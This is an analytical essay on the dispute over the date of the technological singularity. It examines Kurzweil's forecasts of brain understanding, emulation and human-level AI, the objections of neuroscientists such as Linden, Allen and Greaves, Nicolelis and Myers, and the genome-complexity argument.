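# Brain science and the date of the singularity: forecasting errors by proponents and critics

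## The dispute and the four things being forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and technology changes too fast to foresee. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, dates it to 2045. He bases his case partly on the growth of computing power and partly on a forecast that scientists will soon understand the brain well enough to build machines that work on the same principles. Several neuroscientists have replied that he badly underestimates how long this will take. Other writers, not all of whom share Kurzweil's optimism, argue that the date of thinking machines depends less on neuroscience than the neuroscientists suppose. The dispute is hard to follow because the participants often forecast different events under the same name.

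### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also wrote that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. People can study how humans reason or use language without knowing how neurons do it, and much of the later dispute is about whether that kind of study is enough to build such a machine.

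Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the word "singularity" popular. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, used it for the point at which our existing models of the future stop working, because entities with greater than human intelligence have begun to drive progress. He saw four ways of getting there:

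- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge relied largely on the trend in computer hardware when he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Knowledge of the brain played little part in his choice of dates. He thought the human-computer route was probably much easier than pure AI, because building on existing minds ought to be simpler than first figuring out what we are. He also described how he could be wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most of their colleagues believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and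 the singularity might never come.

Kurzweil set out his version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he puts it at 2045. He expects human-level AI in 2029, by which he means a computer that passes the Turing test by conversing in writing with a judge who cannot tell it from a person. Vinge held that nobody could see past the singularity, but Kurzweil describes the world beyond it at length, as a merger of people with their machines. Kurzweil also relies far more on brain science than Vinge did. Extrapolating from exponential trends in computing and brain scanning, he expected researchers to understand every region of the human brain in detail within two decades, and to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

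### The participants

Most of the exchange took place between 2008 and 2013. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, devoted an issue to the singularity. The editors wrote in their introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, that with a few exceptions the contributors were not on record as either embracing or rejecting the idea. In the same issue, the science journalist John Horgan reported in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) that specialists in real brains found the predictions naive. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi (2008), also writing in that issue, did expect people to create an artificial consciousness "eventually", though perhaps not in the way that the popular scenarios described.

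In August 2010 the biologist and blogger PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's argument that the modest size of the human genome puts a low limit on the complexity of the brain. On 14 July 2011 David Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, disputed the timetable. Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, granted that data about the brain were growing exponentially but denied that understanding was growing exponentially too. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon replied the next day. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, accepted Linden's account of the pace of neuroscience but doubted that anyone needs to understand a brain before copying it. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point the same year and asked Linden for an estimate of his own.

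In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that Kurzweil's timeline would need a "massive acceleration" in the scientific understanding of the brain (Allen and Greaves, 2011). Within about a week, Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* that the two had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had not engaged with the arguments of the book whose title they were parodying (Kurzweil, 2011). In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University known for his work on brain-machine interfaces, went further than any of these critics. He called the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and said that the brain is not computable, so no engineering could reproduce it.

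These critics make different objections. Linden, Allen and Greaves dispute the date of the singularity, while Nicolelis disputes that it is possible. Linden believes that science will ultimately solve the long-standing mysteries of the brain, and Allen and Greaves suppose that a singularity "might one day occur".

### Four events, four dates

The participants are talking about at least four different events. Kurzweil gave a date for each of them.

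| Event | What would have to happen | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the brain | Scientists work out the brain's principles of operation well enough to build something that uses them | Within two decades of 2005 |
| Emulating a brain | A computer model reproduces a particular brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail | Late 2030s |
| Human-level AI | A machine can do the full range of human intellectual work, however its makers built it | 2029 |
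| The singularity | Machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, and change becomes too fast to foresee | 2045 |

Understanding the brain, or reverse-engineering it, is the vaguest of the four, because people disagree about what would count. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, Horgan (2008) equated this goal with cracking the "neural code", the set of rules that turns the electrochemical pulses of brain cells into perceptions, memories and decisions. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because it lets them predict and manipulate things with great precision, even though much about it still puzzles them, and Horgan thought people would accept a theory of the brain on the same terms. By that standard, he was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the code within the next few decades.

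This was the same year as his sceptical article for the engineers. In a later update of that article, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he wrote that neuroscientists still had no idea what the neural code was, and dismissed the singularity as a religious vision rather than a scientific one. A person can consistently expect scientists to understand the brain fairly soon and still think the singularity is a fantasy.

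Emulation differs from simulation, although many authors use the words loosely. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them. For example, a program that predicts a patient's answers to a questionnaire from statistics about similar patients is simulating her answers. An emulation of her brain would produce the answers through modelled neurons connected as hers are. Writers also call the emulation of a person's brain "uploading".

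Hanson argued that the builders of an emulation need good models of how an individual cell's output signals and internal state change with the signals it receives, but do not need to know how the connected cells together produce perception or choice. Allen and Greaves were less optimistic, even about the cells. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a step-by-step summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reports their view that a good scan is not enough, because the modeller must also know how the scanned parts behave, and scientists know little about that. The two sides therefore disagree about which level must be understood well and how far off that understanding is.

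Authors set different standards for human-level AI. Kurzweil's Turing test requires convincing conversation. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to beat the best human minds at everything, which is well above human level. Koch and Tononi described a machine that can experience the colour red, feel pain and fall in love. Whether a machine could do all of a mathematician's work and whether it would also have experiences are separate questions, and a forecast about one does not settle the other.

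Finally, the singularity requires machines to go well beyond the human level. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a superior one soon after. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity.

Some of these events would imply others. A working emulation of a healthy adult's brain, running at a useful speed, would come close to being a human-level AI, so a date for emulation is also roughly a latest date for human-level AI. But engineers might build a human-level machine that does not resemble any brain, and they might do it while the neural code is still unsolved.

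Kurzweil allowed two decades for a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions. That period ended in 2025, and neuroscientists do not have that understanding. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still open. If engineers meet it with methods that draw little on neuroscience, Kurzweil will have been right about AI despite being wrong about how soon the brain would be understood. Linden will have been right that insight into the brain comes slowly, but anyone who inferred from his article that thinking machines must also come slowly will have been wrong.

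### The chain of the forecast

Kurzweil argues that better tools (scanners, microscopes, faster computers) will yield more data about the brain, that the data will lead to understanding, and that the understanding will lead to a machine that thinks. Predicting when this will happen also requires an estimate of how much there is to understand, because the rate of progress alone doesn't determine a date.

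Critics dispute this claim least: that better tools yield more data. Linden accepts that scanners, microscopes and gene-sequencing machines have improved exponentially, and he finds it reasonable to imagine that they will continue to. But he objects to Kurzweil's forecast that blood-cell-sized robots ("nanobots") will explore the brain from inside during the 2020s, because living brain tissue has almost no room for them to move.

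The size of the problem is more controversial. Myers's quarrel with Kurzweil is about this, as is the old worry about what a single neuron can do. Many estimates of the brain's computing power count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send one another. In the Scientific American update, Horgan cites the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspects that the brain also processes information through genetic and hormonal mechanisms. If Rose is right, those estimates could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

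Linden, like Allen and Greaves, focuses on the step from data to understanding. Linden accuses Kurzweil of confusing the collection of biological data with biological insight. Allen and Greaves add the "complexity brake", their claim that each advance in understanding a natural system reveals more complexity, which slows the next advance.

Nicolelis, Hanson and Cannon all question the step from understanding the brain to building a machine. Nicolelis denies that even excellent neuroscience could lead to one. Hanson and Cannon doubt that high-level understanding is necessary, at least for emulation. If Hanson and Cannon are right, Linden could be correct in everything he says about neuroscience and still not have shown that uploading is far off.

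Refuting one step in Kurzweil's argument defeats his case for the date, but it does not show that the date is wrong, because the machine may arrive by some other route. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Allen and Greaves list three ways of getting the necessary software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They argue that each is unlikely to succeed by 2045, so their conclusion depends on forecasts about both AI research and neuroscience. AI Impacts did not think they had supported either forecast well enough, since slow progress does not rule out success by 2045 without some measure of how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go. The same complaint applies to most of the critics, and to a proponent who predicts an early date after measuring the growth of the data but not the growth of the understanding.

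### Overconfidence in both directions

Each side accuses the other of overconfidence. A forecaster is overconfident when she is more certain of her forecasts than their accuracy warrants. If she gives each of a hundred forecasts a 95 percent chance of being right, about 95 should turn out right, and if only 60 do, she was overconfident. The test is the same whether she forecasts that something will happen by 2029 or that it will never happen, so it favours neither side. Researchers call the match between stated probabilities and outcomes calibration, and they need many forecasts to measure it.

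A single missed forecast is therefore only weak evidence of poor judgment. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, but he had claimed only that it was more probable than not, and a forecaster with good judgment can still be wrong nearly half the time on such claims. Vinge expressed more confidence with "I'll be surprised," though he did not say how much more. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045, are easy to check but do not show how sure he is.

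On the other side, Linden wrote that useful mind-uploading by the 2020s or even the 2030s "seems overly optimistic", a cautious statement about one of the four events that leaves the 2040s open. Allen and Greaves went further. They wrote that the singularity would be "a very long time coming", and ended their article by saying they believe people will still be wondering at the end of the century whether it is near. Their forecast therefore has a date to check it against but, like Kurzweil's, no probability. Nicolelis may have made the boldest forecast in the exchange. His "never" covers every future year and every method anyone might try, so it needs stronger reasons than "by 2029", which covers only a few years and will be settled when they are over.

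## How Kurzweil derived a date for understanding the brain

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used his law of accelerating returns to forecast when computers would be fast enough to run a model of the whole brain, and when scanners would be sharp enough to show a living brain at work. He then assumed that good models would follow soon after these tools, because by his count researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions. He did not extrapolate from a measurement of how fast scientists were coming to understand the brain.

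### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. Kurzweil attributes this growth to feedback. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used existing computers to design new ones, so each generation speeds up work on the next. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. By his reckoning, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and about every year by 2005.

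Kurzweil accepts that each method's performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. But he expects a new method to take over each time. In computing he counts five methods (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits), and he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. Anyone who extends his curve is therefore assuming that engineers will keep finding the next method in time.

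### How much computing a brain needs

Kurzweil gives two estimates of the brain's computing power, in calculations per second (cps). The lower one, 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion), is for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without modelling every neuron. He reached it by scaling up from parts of the brain whose work engineers had already imitated.

| Part of the brain | Computing needed for that part | Scaling to the whole brain | Result |
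|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing layer of the retina (from the roboticist Hans Moravec) | 10 million detections of edges and movement a second, at 100 instructions each: 10⁹ | The brain weighs 75,000 times as much | About 10¹⁴ |
| Regions that locate sounds (from the auditory researcher Lloyd Watts) | 10¹¹ | They hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so multiply by 1,000 | About 10¹⁴ |
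| Patch of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum (from a University of Texas simulation) | 10⁸, or 10⁴ per neuron | The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons | About 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil took the rough agreement as a sign that the method was sound, and raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in each case he had to assume that a gram of tissue, or a neuron, needs about as much computing elsewhere in the brain as in the part that somebody imitated. The imitated parts handle the senses and movement, and Kurzweil himself describes the cerebral cortex, which does our planning and most of our conscious thinking, as the part that scientists understand least. If neurons in the cortex do much more than neurons in the retina, all three results are too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

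The higher estimate, 10¹⁹ cps, is for simulating individual neurons and their parts. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections from each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. A connection takes five milliseconds to reset, so together they can pass on roughly 10¹⁶ signals a second. Kurzweil allows about 1,000 calculations per signal because a neuron's branches combine their inputs in complicated ways, which brings the total to 10¹⁹ cps. He regards this as an upper bound. He thinks the lower estimate is enough for a machine with human abilities, but that uploading may require the higher one because the copy has to preserve a particular person's memories and personality.

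He estimated memory in the same two ways. An expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of her subject, such as chess positions or the meanings of words. If that is one percent of everything she knows, and each chunk takes a million bits to store, her memory holds 10¹³ bits. Recording the state of every connection instead would take about 10¹⁸ bits.

Kurzweil based his hardware dates on the growth of computing. A personal computer in 2005 could do just over 10⁹ cps, and his chart showed a thousand dollars buying 10¹⁶ by 2025. He brought this forward to about 2020 because special-purpose chips can do repetitive work a thousand times more cheaply and most computers on the internet are idle most of the time. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ cps around 2010. In *So what is the singularity?*, a question-and-answer summary of the book, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that most informed observers now accepted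 the hardware forecast and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms, which he expected to come from the brain.

### Scanners and models

Kurzweil compares brain scanning to studying an unfamiliar computer with magnetic sensors placed around its case. Engineers could tell that one circuit board becomes active whenever the machine updates a database, but not how it encodes or transforms the data. To learn that, they would need probes on the circuits themselves. Neuroscientists in 2005 still mostly measured the brain from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, could distinguish points one to three millimetres apart but took seconds to register a change. Magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, could follow changes within a thousandth of a second but could not distinguish points less than about a centimetre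 apart.

Kurzweil reports that the resolution of scanners that work from outside the skull was doubling about every twelve months "per unit volume". At that rate, the number of points a scanner can distinguish in a cubic millimetre doubles each year, but its sharpness in each direction improves by only about 26 percent. Over twenty years, the number of points grows by a factor of a million and the sharpness by a factor of a hundred. Starting from one millimetre in 2005, Kurzweil's own trend therefore gives a resolution of a hundredth of a millimetre in 2025, which is roughly the width of a neuron's cell body and much too coarse to show the connections between neurons.

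Kurzweil also had in mind a scanner at Texas A&M University that could image a whole mouse brain in a month at a resolution of 250 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but only after cutting it into slices. A camera under development at the University of Pennsylvania could record about a hundred living neurons at once, but only if a surgeon had exposed the surface of the brain and the cells lay within a hundredth of a millimetre of the camera. To see a whole living brain in such detail, Kurzweil counted on nanobots, which he expected in the 2020s. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and transmit their findings wirelessly. To get past the tightly packed cells that separate the blood from the brain, he suggested, among other solutions, that a nanobot could stay in the capillary and push a very thin arm through the wall, since almost every neuron lies within two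 or three cell widths of a capillary. The nanobots would still have to be built, but this design would partly answer Linden's later objection that brain tissue has no room for robots to move about in.

Kurzweil cites models and simulations of "a couple dozen of the brain's several hundred regions" as proof that reverse-engineering had begun. One of his main examples is the Texas simulation of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The researchers modelled about 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections, and had a computer wire them together at random within rules taken from biology. They then used the simulation to repeat a classic experiment, in which an experimenter sounds a tone and blows a puff of air at a person's eyelid. After a hundred or more repetitions, the person learns to blink at the tone alone, and unlearns this if the tone keeps coming without the puff. Once the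 researchers had adjusted various settings, the simulated cerebellum learned and unlearned in much the same way. When they deleted parts of it, it failed in ways similar to rabbits with a damaged cerebellum.

This is good evidence that the simulation captured something about how the circuit learns. But the cerebellum has about fifty billion neurons, five million for every one in the simulation. Kurzweil does not think this matters much, because the cerebellum repeats the same basic wiring billions of times. That is a fair reply for the cerebellum, but it is also a reason to expect other regions to be harder.

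Another of Kurzweil's examples involves less understanding of the brain. Ted Berger and his colleagues at the University of Southern California wanted to replace part of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form long-term memories. They stimulated slices of rat hippocampus millions of times, recorded which output followed each input, and put a mathematical model of the relationship on a chip. They planned to test whether the chip could restore memory in animals after disabling that region. If it did, the chip would be useful to patients, but the team could have built it without learning how the hippocampus stores memories. The chip is a simulation in the strict sense, and Kurzweil counts it towards the same total as models that explain how a circuit works.

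Kurzweil also expects models to keep up with data because complicated parts often make simpler wholes. The physics of a transistor is difficult, but an engineer needs only a few pages to describe what a computer with billions of them does. A pancreatic cell is complex, but a device can regulate a patient's insulin without imitating any cells. Kurzweil expects brain regions to be simpler than neurons in the same way. Engineers, however, design computers so that programmers can ignore the transistors, and brains did not evolve to let anyone ignore their neurons. Kurzweil quotes the computational neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who thinks that no one who studies neurons could honestly treat them as a separate level of computation, because so many processes inside and around them affect their signals. Kurzweil answers that researchers have made considerable progress in describing these processes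 mathematically. That progress helps anyone who wants to simulate the processes, but it does not show that a modeller can safely leave them out.

### From the tools to the dates

Kurzweil writes that within twenty years computing power will grow at least a millionfold and scanners will be vastly better, so researchers will have the tools to model the entire brain by the 2020s. Because he believes that models lag only slightly behind the data, he dates the models to the 2020s too. His other milestones follow from that date.

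| Date | Milestone | Kurzweil's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ cps | Growth of computing |
| About 2020 | A thousand dollars buys 10¹⁶ cps | Growth of computing, special chips, idle computers |
| 2020s | Nanobots scan living brains from inside | Shrinking electronics and machinery |
| Mid-2020s | Researchers have effective models of the whole brain | Better tools, and the regions modelled so far |
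| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Brain models running on fast enough hardware |
| Early 2030s | A thousand dollars buys 10¹⁹ cps and 10¹⁸ bits of memory | Growth of computing |
| End of the 2030s | Uploading succeeds | All of the above, and some years of refinement |

Kurzweil gave much the same order of events in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in the online magazine Edge. He expected affordable hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030, and he thought machine intelligence would dominate biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050. He said the software would draw on hundreds of brain regions, each with its own methods.

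The middle of the schedule leaves little room for delay. If nanobots arrive in the late 2020s, they cannot contribute to models due by the middle of the decade, and researchers must rely on the other scanners.

Uploading comes last partly because Kurzweil thinks it depends on understanding the brain. He writes that one could in theory copy a brain without understanding its overall plan, but that this is unlikely to work in practice because the people making the copy have to know which details matter. They might need to record the exact shape and position of certain molecules at each connection, or only the overall amounts. He expected a machine that passes the Turing test to confirm that researchers had identified the right details. He is closer to Allen and Greaves than to Cannon on whether copying a brain requires understanding it.

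Kurzweil used almost no neuroscience to date the singularity itself. He expected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ cps and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy 10³⁵ cps. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each come to 10²⁶ cps, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all the people alive. He chose 2045 because he considered that a profound enough change. He calculated only hardware capacity, and assumed that by then somebody would have written software to make intelligent use of it.

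### Why a much bigger task barely moves the date

If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times too low, computers that double in power every year would need only ten more years to make up the difference, because ten doublings multiply their power by 1,024. If computers improved at a steady linear rate, the work would take a thousand times as long. In general, when capacity doubles every *d* years and the task is *k* times larger than expected, the delay is *d* × log₂ *k* years.

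| The task is larger by a factor of | Delay if capacity doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years | Delay according to Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10 years | 20 years | About 8 years |
| One million | 20 years | 40 years | About 15 years |
| One billion | 30 years | 60 years | About 21 years |

Kurzweil's own figures are lower because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking.

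By this arithmetic, even a large underestimate of the brain's complexity would not change Kurzweil's forecast much. Even the ten-billion-fold shortfall that worried Vinge would close after only about 33 doublings. Neuroscientists often say that the brain is far more complicated than Kurzweil supposes, and they may be right without damaging his forecast much. For the same reason, his genome argument matters less to his timetable than the dispute over it suggests.

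The rate of growth matters far more. If the doubling time increases from one year to two, a twenty-year forecast becomes a forty-year one, and if growth levels off before computers are powerful enough, the predicted event never happens. Critics can therefore move the date furthest by disputing the speed of progress, or whether it is exponential at all.

### Whether understanding doubles

Kurzweil calculated his delays of eight, fifteen and 21 years for computing power. They apply to neuroscience only if understanding also doubles at regular intervals. Suppose that data about the brain double every year for twenty years, a millionfold increase. If understanding grows in proportion to the data, it also grows a millionfold, and mistakes about the size of the task hardly matter. But if each doubling of the data brings the same fixed amount of insight, understanding grows by the same amount each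 year, and a task a thousand times larger takes a thousand times as long. Both cases are simplifications, but the data grow equally fast in both, so measuring the data cannot show which is closer to the truth. Linden's distinction between data and insight bears directly on this question.

Kurzweil says that databases of brain scans and of models were doubling in size about once a year. A bigger database of models might mean more understanding, or just more models. He can plot the resolution of scanners, but understanding has no agreed unit. The closest measure in his book is the number of brain regions that researchers had modelled. Had that number doubled every year, it would have grown from a couple of dozen to several hundred in about four years, and neuroscientists would have finished around 2009. Kurzweil allowed two decades, so he evidently did not expect finished models to accumulate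 that fast. His date is a judgment about when the tools would be good enough, and the exponential curves support only his forecast of how the tools would improve.

### The charge of linear thinking

Kurzweil often met colleagues who thought it would take a century or more to understand the brain's methods in detail. He accused them of an "intuitive linear" view of the future because they assumed the field would keep advancing at its recent pace. This mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He thought scientists were especially prone to it and called their version "scientist's pessimism". He argued that they are so absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem that they forget how much better their tools will become. He added that, with more than 50,000 neuroscientists writing for over 300 journals, even specialists missed much of what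 their colleagues had achieved.

Kurzweil has a rule for correcting such forecasts. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the present rate would take only about 25 years. (If the rate doubles smoothly, the answer is closer to 30.) He applied the rule when a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the current pace, but said it would take 25 because progress is accelerating. Applied to his colleagues' estimate of a century for understanding the brain, the same rule gives a date in the early 2030s, close to his own. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about the pace of progress rather than how hard the brain is to understand.

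His best example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. But a job of that size takes about fourteen years if output doubles every year, and scientists completed the genome in 2003. The sceptics had made the error Kurzweil describes. However, the scientists sequencing the genome knew how long it was and what would count as finishing it, so they could measure how much closer each new machine brought them. Neuroscientists have no such measure of what remains to be understood.

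Kurzweil also cites an exchange he had at a 2003 conference with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Watson predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a single gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. No such drug appeared within ten years. The tools of genetics had improved as fast as he expected, but turning a result in mice into a safe drug for humans had not sped up as much.

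*The Singularity Is Near* contains dozens of exponential graphs, and the *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, published on a forum for readers interested in AI and rationality, says that he seems to have cherry-picked them. The reviewer still finds Kurzweil's picture of the future closer to the truth than most people's. In the discussion below the review, one reader points out that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976, and others add that nuclear power, construction costs and drug discovery also failed to accelerate. Another replies that many technologies, including solar power and DNA sequencing, do improve by a steady percentage each year for long periods. Both sides can be right, since some fields grow exponentially for decades and others stall. Kurzweil can fairly say that people underestimate exponential growth where it exists, but before applying that criticism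 to neuroscientists, he would have to show that understanding of the brain grows exponentially, as computing power does.

### What he kept in 2024

In June 2024, Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which kept both of his main dates, 2029 and 2045. In his 2005 derivation, effective models of the whole brain came first, and human-level AI followed within about five years. Neuroscientists still lack those models, so their delay should push back the 2029 date too, unless engineers can develop the software another way.

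In the 2005 question-and-answer summary, Kurzweil described the main benefit of understanding the brain as a bigger "toolkit" for building AI. In the book, he expected engineers to combine the brain's principles with methods from other AI research. But he also believed that AI researchers had relied on methods unlike the brain's mainly because they lacked the instruments to study it, and he called copying the brain's design the most compelling way to get the software.

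## Whether the genome shows that the brain is simple

Kurzweil thinks there is less to understand about the brain than most people suppose, because the human genome, which guides the brain's growth, contains less information than Microsoft Word. In August 2010 Myers called this reasoning nonsense, and Kurzweil replied within days. Kurzweil was right about the size of the genome, but its size does not show how long it will take to understand the brain.

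### From base pairs to lines of code

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits. Much of the sequence repeats, so it can be compressed without loss by storing repeated passages only once. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil put the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and assigned slightly more than half of it to the brain. In August 2010, around the time of his talk at the Singularity Summit, he used a figure of 50 million bytes and converted the brain's half into an equivalent amount of computer code. Ganapati reported the calculation in the *Wired* story *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*.

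| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each | 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes (Kurzweil says about 800 million) |
| Compressed genome | Repetition removed, for a roughly 16-fold reduction | 50 million bytes |
| The brain's share | About half | 25 million bytes |
| Computer code | About 25 bytes a line | 1 million lines |

Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain.

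The last step is imprecise, because ordinary computer code is repetitive and writing out 25 million bytes of compressed information would probably take several million lines. But Kurzweil's argument does not depend on such details. Even uncompressed, the genome contains only six billion bits, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10¹⁸ bits that Kurzweil allows for the connections in an adult brain.

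He also considered what a fertilised egg contains besides its genome, such as the proteins that control which genes are active and the machinery that builds new proteins. He judged that these would not change the order of magnitude.

### What the estimate is meant to limit

Kurzweil estimates that specifying a brain before it has learned anything takes at most 25 million bytes of information. He writes that the brain's complexity then grows about a billionfold as a person interacts with the world. He offered the estimate as an answer to people who thought a comparable system would require trillions of lines of code. He also told Ganapati that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do nothing until somebody trained it.

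In an interview with Big Think, Kurzweil said that so little genetic information can produce hundreds of trillions of connections in the brain "through redundancy." He said the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. The genome needs to describe each module only once.

Information theory can measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first billion digits of pi look irregular, but they are simple by this measure because a program of a few lines can compute them all. Kurzweil claims that a brain's initial design is simple in the same sense, however complicated the brain looks under a microscope.

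### The exchange with Myers

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers attacked the premise that the brain's design is in the genome. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools and regulatory sequences that make cells respond to their surroundings. A brain develops as billions of cells interact, and what each cell does depends on its neighbours and its history. Deriving a brain from the genome would therefore require simulating all of development.

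One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. He reckoned that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how cells multiply, but biologists could not deduce this from its sequence. They had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others. Myers added that nobody could yet calculate from a protein's sequence how it folds. Ten years later the AI program AlphaFold could predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but a protein's shape does not reveal everything it does in a living cell.

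Kurzweil replied that he had forecast an understanding of the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He also said he had never proposed reverse-engineering the brain from the genome, and had used the genome only as one of several arguments that the brain's design is less complex than some theorists think.

Kurzweil was right on both points. Ganapati's story had said "only a decade away", and the corrected version, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), says two decades. Kurzweil's 2005 book relies on scanners and models of brain regions, and no step in his timetable involves computing a brain from DNA, so Myers's protein examples refute a plan that Kurzweil did not have. The story invited the misreading by presenting the genome calculation as the reason a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. But it also quoted Kurzweil as saying that the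 aim was to understand how the brain operates, not necessarily "a grand simulation", whereas Myers told his readers that Kurzweil meant software that simulates all the brain's functions.

Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the date had never been his point, and restated his objection without referring to proteins. If a process starts with some information and later interactions add more, the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word must require very little information. A programmer who wrote a perfect emulator of the processor would still have to buy the game *Halo: Reach* or work out how to write it.

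The comparison works well for what a brain learns. A person's languages and memories come from the world outside the skull, much as a computer's software comes from programmers outside the chip. Kurzweil accepts this, which is why he says that a simulated brain needs training. The comparison is less convincing for the embryo, which Myers had emphasized most. When molecules and cells interact according to fixed laws, their interactions alone add no information in the technical sense, just as running a program for pi adds none. If the same egg in the same conditions always grew into the same brain, a description of the egg, the conditions and the laws of chemistry would also describe the brain. That description would be short, though running it on a computer might be hopelessly slow.

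### What chance and experience add

However, according to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), genetic programs do not uniquely determine the brain's connections, because random variation in development and gene activity, along with environmental influences, produces differences that nobody could predict from the genome alone. An exact description of one newborn's brain would have to include these differences, and could be far longer than 25 million bytes.

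How much this matters depends on what someone wants to build. An engineer who wants a working brain, but not a copy of a particular one, can let a computer make random choices within the same rules, as the Texas researchers did when they wired up their simulated cerebellum. Someone who wants to upload a person has to record how the accidents turned out in that person's brain. Myers made a related point about pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. They share many features, but each is "as unique as a snowflake", and he argued that a model with identical neurons would not work even as a generic brain. He is probably right, but a computer can easily generate random variation. It is harder to determine how many of the differences between neurons are meaningful.

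Kurzweil had limited his claim to the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella objected that there is no such brain. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and vision with two eyes develops only if both eyes see. The motor system needs practice at moving against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. A computer cannot replace these inputs with random numbers, because their structure shapes the circuits. At most, then, Kurzweil's 25 million bytes specify something that will become a working brain if it has a body and a fairly normal childhood. On Novella's account, some of the training that Kurzweil thinks of as filling a finished brain with knowledge is still part of building the brain.

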